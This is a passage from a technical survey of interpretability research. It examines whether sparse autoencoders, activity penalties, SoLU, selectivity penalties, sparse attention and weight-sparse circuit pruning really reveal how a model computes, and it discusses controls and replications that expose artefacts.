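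The researchers then fitted SAEs to real models and held one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 units and an L0 of 160, fitted to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one unit | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
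| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the concept test, a classifier must identify a property of a text, such as its language or topic, from the single most informative unit, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replace some unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Explanation scores were also close, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its initial values.

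The concept scores are strong evidence that this test is too easy. With 73,728 units to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance, and even an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.638. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons across models, layers and designs.

The baseline for the editing scores is 0.5, because each score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.054 above that baseline, and the fully trained one scored 0.220 above it, about four times as much. At layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so a small gap between them and the random versions is little evidence about either.

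The SAE whose decoder stayed near its start matched the fully trained one, but its decoder was not really random. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by about 37 degrees. A unit can meet this constraint with the direction 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is its random start and f is a feature direction at right angles to r. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the feature, lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691.

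The encoder was also free to learn in both versions with a constrained decoder. The encoder determines when a unit is active, and explanation scores and concept tests depend on that activity, so constraining the decoder doesn't randomise what these tests measure. Fixing the encoder does randomise it, and only about 30% of units then had explanation scores above 0.7. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the headline comparison suggests. Common scores are poor at distinguishing a well-trained dictionary from a badly constrained one, but a dictionary with truly random parts usually scores worse.

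### Different seeds, different features

The random initial weights matter in ordinary SAEs too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the units of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

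Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units, fitted to an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,000 units fitted to Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's units appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these units had accurate descriptions, so a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss readable features that another run would have found.

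The threshold of 0.7 is strict. If two units share a direction and differ only by independent noise, each needs a similarity of about 0.84 with that direction for the pair to reach 0.7. Two units that had partly learned the same feature f from different random starts r, each of the form 0.8r + 0.6f, would have a similarity of only 0.36. Some unmatched units may therefore be noisy copies of each other, but noise is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found that unmatched units usually had unrelated meanings.

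Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 TopK SAEs to GPT-2 and measured how often each unit recurred across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 units, of which 64 were active per token. About 52% of units recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5% of runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

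Stable units also contribute more to the model's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable units from the reconstruction, the predictions got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable units, to compensate for their being active less often, did far less harm. The unstable units more often responded to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable units.

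The directions of unstable units fall in much the same subspace from run to run, so these units are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. The SAE reveals the plane, but with so many features in two dimensions, many sets of directions describe the data about equally well, and the random start affects which set the SAE learns.

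The form of sparsity pressure strongly affects stability. On GPT-2, L1 SAEs with about 62 active units per token had 81% stable units and 0.3% unstable ones. However, they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs with 64 active units. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active units made features less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Sparsity pressure thus partly determines which dictionary an SAE learns, and stronger pressure makes the result depend less on chance. Agreement between runs still does not guarantee accuracy, since the L1 SAE did far worse than the TopK SAE in Tang and colleagues' test with known features.

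Stability across seeds can also distinguish trained networks from random ones when explanation scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable units collapsed, even though the units' descriptions could still score highly. If random layers merely passed on the text's features in a form that SAEs could identify, those features should have recurred across seeds. The collapse suggests that much of what an SAE finds in a random network is one arbitrary description among many.

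### What the model loses when an SAE replaces its activations

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so researchers also measure how much the error matters to the model. They replace the activations h with ĥ, let the rest of the model run, and compare its loss at predicting the next token. The usual measure is

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with the activations set to zero.

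Comparing the reconstruction with zeros makes it look better than it is. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers 97.5% of the loss, but the increase of 0.2 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 18%. This is a substantial loss of ability for a language model, and a researcher who studies only the SAE's units can't tell what the missing part of the activations did.

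A good value for loss recovered is also weak evidence that the features are right. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the loss as training on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow. The proof assumes that only one set of features minimises the training loss and that training finds it, and more data alone guarantees neither.

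*Sanity Checks* found a similar result with a different method. SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random initialization came close to fully trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on prediction loss, and sometimes did better. Random networks can't serve as a control for this measure because they predict text badly whether or not an SAE replaces their activations.

### How far the defence of SAEs answers the controls

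Defenders of SAEs can reply to the random-network control that the readable units describe real structure in text rather than structure the SAE imposed. Several results support this. *The Dead Salmons* reports that a linear probe predicted places' locations from Pythia-160M's token embeddings with an R² of about 0.45, and still reached 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through all the model's layers with random weights. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words tend to be sparse in a way that matches their meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, SAEs find readable units in random networks mainly when the input already contains them.

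Even so, to support a claim about what the model learned, researchers need something that the random network lacks, such as accurately described units that respond to many different tokens, or features that recur across seeds. The reply does not apply to the experiments on SAEs with random parts or on seed instability, because those used trained models.

Steering addresses the random-network control more directly. If increasing a unit's activation changes a trained model's behaviour in a way that matches the unit's label, then the direction affects the model's computation, and a random network has no sensible behaviour to change. Steering is weaker evidence against the control that uses SAEs with random parts, because the version with a nearly fixed decoder was as good at editing facts as the fully trained one. This shows that successful edits don't require the best-fitting dictionary, but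 not that arbitrary directions work, since training could still turn each of that decoder's directions partway towards a feature.

SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different units, and steering does not settle which units the model uses. Suppose one SAE has units with orthogonal directions a and b, and another has units with directions (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A researcher can push the model one step along a by raising the first SAE's unit for a by 1, or by raising both of the second SAE's units by about 0.71. Both SAEs support the same edits, so successful steering with either one doesn't show which pair of units the model uses, if it uses either.

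The best reply to seed instability is that a dictionary can still be useful even if another seed would have produced a different one. Paulo and Belrose take this view themselves, calling SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Someone who wants to find where a model represents a topic, or to form a hypothesis for a later experiment, may not need a uniquely correct dictionary. Researchers can also reduce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly retrained the resulting SAE. Its features were more stable than those of an ordinary SAE, and it explained almost as much variance.

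The usefulness of SAEs doesn't show that they can list all of a model's features, a more ambitious hope that Paulo and Belrose trace to early work on SAEs. The purpose of such a list was to verify that the model will never lie. A single run leaves out readable features that other runs find, so the absence of a deception feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none. Claims that SAEs are useful also need controls that compare them with what a researcher could do using a simpler tool, such as a probe or the model's own neurons.

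## Penalising activity while a network trains

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a penalty on activity during training changes the model itself, so readable neurons in the trained network are real parts of it. It is still unclear whether ordinary training would have produced them too, and what happened to the structure that was hard to read. The penalty may have *selected* one of several networks that would do the task equally well. It could also have *displaced* structure, an outcome the four answers don't cover. This happens if the penalty makes neurons look cleaner by moving the unreadable part of the computation to a place researchers don't inspect.

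### Why an energy cost can give each neuron one factor

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, gave a mathematical reason why single neurons might represent single factors, which are quantities that vary in the data, such as an animal's position. They assumed that activity can't be negative and that it uses energy, which they measured as the average sum of squared activations.

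Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A network could represent each with its own neuron, with activations e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where the bias of 1 is just large enough to prevent negative values. Each neuron has a variance of 1/3 and a mean of 1, so the total energy is 8/3. The network could instead mix the factors, with activations (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2. These carry the same information and have the same variance, but both factors can lower a neuron's activation at once, so each bias has to be larger and the total energy rises to 14/3.

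For any number of neurons, and independent factors that range from −a to a with variance σ², the lowest possible energy is

energy = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j. C is the total variance, which the theory holds fixed so that the network can't save energy by falling silent. The second term is zero only if every neuron carries at most one factor.

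Both neurons in the unmixed code are active on almost every input, so this is not an argument for sparsity. Whittington and colleagues report that sparsity constraints did not separate the factors in their simulations, and they credit non-negativity instead. Zhou and Klindt's units learned single features without a sparsity penalty, and they depended on the same combination of non-negativity and a penalty on squared activity.

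A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, but its published version was wrong. The correction adds the assumption that each activation is a linear function of the factors, and gives a counterexample to the theorem without that assumption. In the counterexample, four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, one part each. For any input, at least one neuron in each positive-negative pair is silent, so none needs a bias. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same total size.

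A code made from the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ would also have an energy cost of 2/3, because rotating the axes doesn't change a sum of squares. Minimising energy therefore doesn't favour the readable code over the mixed one. An L1 cost would favour the mixed code, whose average total activity is 0.94 instead of 1. ReLU networks can use codes of this kind, so the theorems don't explain why their neurons would separate factors. The evidence for those networks comes from simulations, in which deep ReLU networks with all the constraints separated the factors, though only in the later layers when the input was a nonlinear function of the factors.

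### Which combinations of factors can occur

Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than the linear theory needs. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the outcome depends mainly on whether the factors can take extreme values together. For two uncorrelated factors centred on zero, a neuron that carries both saves energy only if

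b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is its bias and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of two separate neurons. Suppose each factor ranges from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, a neuron carrying e₁ + e₂ needs a bias of 2, and since 4 is more than 1 + 1, separate neurons are cheaper. If |e₁| + |e₂| never exceeds 1, a bias of 1 is enough and mixing is cheaper. In one test, removing a single data point at a corner of the range switched the best code from separate to mixed.

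The pattern also held in nonlinear networks. Removing corner combinations from the data mixed the neurons much more than adding a similar amount of statistical dependence while keeping the corners. The same pattern may explain why grid cells behaved differently in two experiments. Their firing patterns warped towards rewards that stayed in fixed places, but they kept a purely spatial code when rewards were sometimes scattered at random. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, and the neurons stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards.

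A neuron can be polysemantic because mixing factors is the efficient way to encode the data, even when the network has plenty of neurons. It can also look polysemantic because the researcher's list of factors is incomplete. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have judged the neurons encoding the third to be polysemantic.

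In the linear case, the energy penalty selects among networks that predict equally well. It selects readable neurons only when the data have the right shape.

### Equally good solutions in toy networks

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) give clearer evidence of selection. They projected 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was present in 1 out of 64 inputs, so an input contained 8 features on average. To test the neurons, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses.

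Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. Networks trained at low rates had many neurons that each responded to a large share of the features. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably prevent them from activating on weak interference from other features.

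Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started every bias near −1, which silenced the neurons, and let weight decay shrink the biases towards zero until the neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network minimised only the task loss. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss. The best L1 penalty on activations gave comparable results, but stronger penalties worsened task performance and weaker ones left more polysemantic neurons.

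The starting biases *selected* one of several solutions with equal task loss. With more than 512 neurons for the 512 features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss than networks whose biases started near zero. With 256 to 512 neurons their loss was slightly higher, and with 128 or fewer there was no clear difference. Even the most monosemantic networks with 1,024 neurons had about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a language model represents per neuron, so it is unclear which of these cases applies to language models.

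### How an L1 penalty can produce polysemantic neurons

Pressure towards sparse activity can also make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random starting weights, not on a shortage of neurons. Their model is an autoencoder with n features, only one of which is active at a time, and m hidden neurons. It encodes feature i with a list of weights Wᵢ, one per neuron, and is trained with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations.

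Without the penalty, the hidden layer could be rotated freely and no single neuron would have a special meaning. With it, each feature settles on one neuron. Leaving aside interference between features and constant factors, the weight of feature i on neuron k changes in size at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) |Wᵢₖ| − λ

The first part is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for every weight. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, so the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight usually ends up representing the feature.

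Two features can start with the same winner. For any given pair the chance is 1/m, because the second feature's largest weight is equally likely to be on any of the m neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

expected number of collisions = n(n − 1) / 2m

In about half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then activates the other's output, and the feature with the smaller weight loses the neuron. In the other half the signs differ, so the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. Each feature's effect on the other's output is negative, so a ReLU removes it and nothing pushes the features apart. That leaves about n²/4m shared neurons when collisions are rare.

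For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons when m is 256 and about 4 when m is 4,096. Simulations across this range matched the formula well. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to reduce collisions, since it would take more than 32,640 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

Two assumptions make it easier for the model's features to share a neuron. Its hidden neurons can take negative values, unlike ReLU neurons, and its features never occur together, so sharing causes no interference. If two features on one neuron were both active at full strength, they would cancel and the network would lose both, so training would favour separating them. The second assumption is more realistic for unrelated features that rarely appear in the same input. In this model the penalty *selects* the neurons as the units that carry features, but chance determines which features share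 one.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested pressure of this kind in language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They added no penalty and instead changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. In the usual function, GeLU, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

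SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The function shrinks a feature less when it sits on one neuron than when it is spread over several. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so it keeps about 95% of its length. An input of (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it keeps only 25%.

SoLU alone appeared to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. With it, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model of between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

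Members of the research team measured readability by looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, and they didn't know which model the neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. With 240 neurons of each kind, that gap is more than five standard errors. In the 64-layer models, with 60 neurons of each kind, the figures were 33% and 42%, a gap of about one standard error. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

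SoLU accounted for only part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models.

The LayerNorm also weakens the pressure SoLU is supposed to apply. It cancels any common scale factor, so the softmax denominator doesn't affect what the network computes. When no single-neuron feature dominates, SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, and the LayerNorm enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues worried that models were using this to "smuggle" features through in small activations. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but the result is unsurprising given the scale argument.

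Elhage and colleagues also treated the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since models did better when features could share neurons. This evidence is weak because they had originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of activations and improve optimisation, and it may have helped for those reasons.

They later lost confidence in the readability measure. Evaluators saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, which show whether it is monosemantic when very active, but SoLU pushes unrelated features into weaker activations. The extra readable neurons are *built in*, since matched ordinary models had fewer of them, but some of the difficulty of interpreting the model was probably *displaced*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this displacement as the method's main limitation.

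### Turning class selectivity up and down

Any pressure on individual neurons could displace structure in this way, and an earlier study of image classifiers included checks for it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class, and μ_rest is its average for the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the mean selectivity of all units to the training loss, with a weight that could be set to encourage or discourage selectivity.

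Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In ResNet18, a network trained on a small version of the ImageNet photo collection, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A second network, ResNet20, lost about 2 percentage points when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and the strongest reward lowered ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

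The penalty could have spread each class preference over several units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations were less selective in the penalised networks than in ordinary ones, so the penalty had removed most of the selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations scored about the same whatever the penalty, which suggests that the penalty only displaced selectivity there. The search covered only linear combinations, so it could have missed selectivity in a more complicated form.

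These results show that image classifiers don't need class-selective units, and that training can create so much selectivity that accuracy falls. They are weaker evidence about readability or sparsity. A unit that responds to fur is easy to describe but has low class selectivity, because many classes of animal have fur. The reward for selectivity also didn't work by silencing units, since most were still active on at least 80% of images at a setting that had already reduced accuracy.

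### Sparse attention

Sparsity pressure can also act on attention, so that each position in a text draws on only a few others. Researchers had expected those few to identify the words that influenced the model's answer. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text classification tasks and found no such benefit. Attention usually acts on internal representations, and the representation at a word's position was only weakly related to the word itself, whether or not attention was sparse. They also found no other plausible way to trace sparse attention back to a small set of influential words, and concluded that sparsity may even make attention less useful as an explanation.

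More recent work uses sparse attention to trace how information moves through a model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers trained to add two-digit numbers, one with a sparsity penalty on attention and one without. Both get the sums right. In the sparse model, the first layer attends to the digits it has to add, and the next attends to the carry only when there is one. In the ordinary model, attention is spread widely and shows no such pattern.

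These findings are compatible, because a sparse pattern can show which positions exchange information without showing what the information is. In two-digit addition, a researcher can guess the information from the position because each digit has an obvious role. But in a film review, the representation at the word "not" may already contain information from the whole sentence, which would make its position a poor guide to what it passes on.

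Both addition models give correct answers, so the penalty selected a readable method, and the sparse pattern is not evidence that the ordinary model adds in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a case closer to models in use, in which researchers fine-tune a trained language model to make its attention sparse. If the fine-tuned model predicts text as well as before, it does not need the attention that fine-tuning removed. But its other weights may have changed to compensate, so the original model could still have depended on the removed connections.

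## Training with most weights set to zero

Penalties on activity leave a network's connections dense. A neuron that responds to a single feature can still have thousands of input weights, so a researcher who knows what it detects may be unable to say how it does so. Gao and colleagues instead make the connections sparse by setting most weights to zero. Each neuron can then read from only a few places in the residual stream, which creates pressure against spreading one concept over many of them. Their sparse models do have small circuits, but the search that extracts a circuit also favours small ones, so some of the structure it finds may be a product of the search.

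### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They were trained on Python code written by earlier OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every training step, a rule zeroes all but the largest weights, keeping the same fraction of each matrix. The rule also applies to biases and token embeddings. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes an update for it. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights, currently 0.9 and 0.05. If the next update moves a zeroed weight to 0.06, that weight replaces the one at 0.05. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

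A model starts fully dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also raised the learning rate as the share fell, and reducing the share gradually gave no benefit without this. They tried to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that it would not permanently stop activating, but many did anyway.

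One component, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, is exempt from the limits on weights (about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models) and activations (1 in 4). With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered.

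### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next. Others test whether it correctly closes one bracket or two, or copies the right variable name.

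To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node a learned number τ. The search keeps the node if τ is positive and ablates it otherwise. This on-off choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token, which is why they call their circuits global and not specific to one input.

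The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. To find settings that reached this target with few nodes, Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled and shifted each finished circuit's outputs to improve its loss, though they were unsure whether this step is justified in general.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the matched dense model's. But the search penalises nodes, and a sparse model has fewer edges between the same number of nodes even before training. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them. If only 1 in 16 of those weights were nonzero, there would be 25 edges, already a 16-fold difference. The edge count therefore doesn't show that a sparse model uses fewer nodes to do a task.

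### How the sparse model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow one at a time. OpenAI counts five residual channels, two MLP neurons, one channel for attention queries and keys, and one for attention values. In this task, the token that opens a string combines a round bracket with a quotation mark. Its embedding writes to one residual channel if the mark is single and to another if it is double.

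Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which type it was.

An attention head in a later layer carries the type to the end of the string. Each earlier token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is what the head copies from it. The detecting neuron supplies the key, and the type neuron supplies the value. The last token has a constant positive query, so it attends most to the token with the largest key. Suppose query times key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19) of the attention, or about 96%. The head copies a positive number if the string opened with a double mark and a negative number if it opened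 with a single one, and the output weights turn that sign into the matching closing mark.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on ordinary Python code as well as on the task. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. One channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose that channel as a good example, and not every node in the circuit is as clean. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other behaviours.

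The researchers picked tasks that looked simple and examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Two of the circuits are messier than the third. The circuit for closing nested lists uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217 edges.

The nested-list circuit did pass a harder test. It estimates a list's nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model started to close nested lists wrongly when they were long, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that existed only in the pruned model would have been unlikely to predict an unexpected mistake in the unpruned one.

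### Weight sparsity, width and activation sparsity

The sparse models differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, so Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total size and the number of active units separately. When total size was fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Increasing sparsity alone therefore makes a model easier to interpret but less capable.

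Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The effect of width is hard to separate from that of sparsity, because widening spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the entries in each weight matrix, so the average neuron has half as many connections and the nonzero share falls to a quarter of what it was. The benefit seems to need both few connections per neuron and enough neurons for concepts to have their own.

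Limiting activations made less difference. A mild limit helped when added to weight sparsity, but stricter limits eventually made models worse on the combination of loss and circuit size. Weight sparsity by itself makes the residual stream sparser, and it also let the researchers allow more active units before features became polysemantic. These experiments varied one setting at a time around a sparse model, so they show that each setting matters but not how much each contributed to the 16-fold difference.

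Two results suggest that readability depends on more than sparsity. Training on more text improved the pretraining loss but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node in a circuit could be replaced by a two-valued switch, which would make it easier to describe. The replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

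### Whether the pruning makes the circuits

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes, so the sparse models' advantage isn't just an effect of counting edges.

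The same researcher then tested whether the circuits matched what the full models do, and found several ways in which they didn't.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a clause such as "when Leo ran home," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model had learned to do this, yet the search found circuits of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer a probability of over 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore still somewhat informative, but a small circuit that does a task well doesn't prove that the model does the task that way.

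Some circuits left out steps that the full model takes, so studying the circuit alone would not reveal them. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned circuit kept none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only value nodes that are strong on names and weak on other tokens.

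Nodes also changed meaning between the pruned and full models. One activated negatively on female names in the pruned model and positively on male names in the full one. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation in the full model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question.

The last test used new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", a circuit can pick the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or it can use a shortcut and pick the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods give the same answer when the names differ in gender, as they did in every prompt used for pruning. If both names are male, the shortcut wrongly gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of prompts with names of different genders and 81% of prompts with names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 searches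 from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

In the terms used for sparse autoencoders, the search *selected* one of several circuits that fit the prompts equally well, and the random start affected which one. More varied prompts would expose this shortcut, but they wouldn't help with the nonsense task, where the search *imposed* a computation that the full model doesn't perform.

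Gao and colleagues had considered whether freezing nodes at their averages could make circuits look better than they are. They argued that this was unlikely, because pushing a network into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but a search that tries many combinations selects for the rare ones that help, and results on the nonsense task suggest it can find them.

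The failures may be milder in the original work. The replication set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. The researcher later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. The researcher applied the conclusion only to the pruning algorithm and did not take the results as evidence against training models with sparse weights.

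### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Before each layer and before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose the stream has length 100 in the full model, and 50 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that favours the right answer. Together they add 10, which is 0.1 after dividing by the length. A circuit that keeps 5 of the 50 adds 1. If ablation has shrunk the stream to length 5, the result after division is 0.2, twice as strong as in the full model. The circuit looks sufficient although it omits 90% of the nodes that contributed to the right answer in the full model.

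The replication prevented this by forcing the pruned model to divide by the same numbers as the full model when normalising. The circuits were then much larger at the same loss. In the larger of two models, the circuits handled same-gender prompts better, but in the smaller one they handled them worse, so normalisation is not the only cause of unfaithful circuits.

### Ablating nodes at random, or in the worst combination

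Nodes outside a circuit can also cancel one another. Suppose one adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard them, even though ablating only one would change the score by 5. A test can detect this if it ablates only some of the nodes outside the circuit, or ablates them partly, but not if it ablates them all at once.

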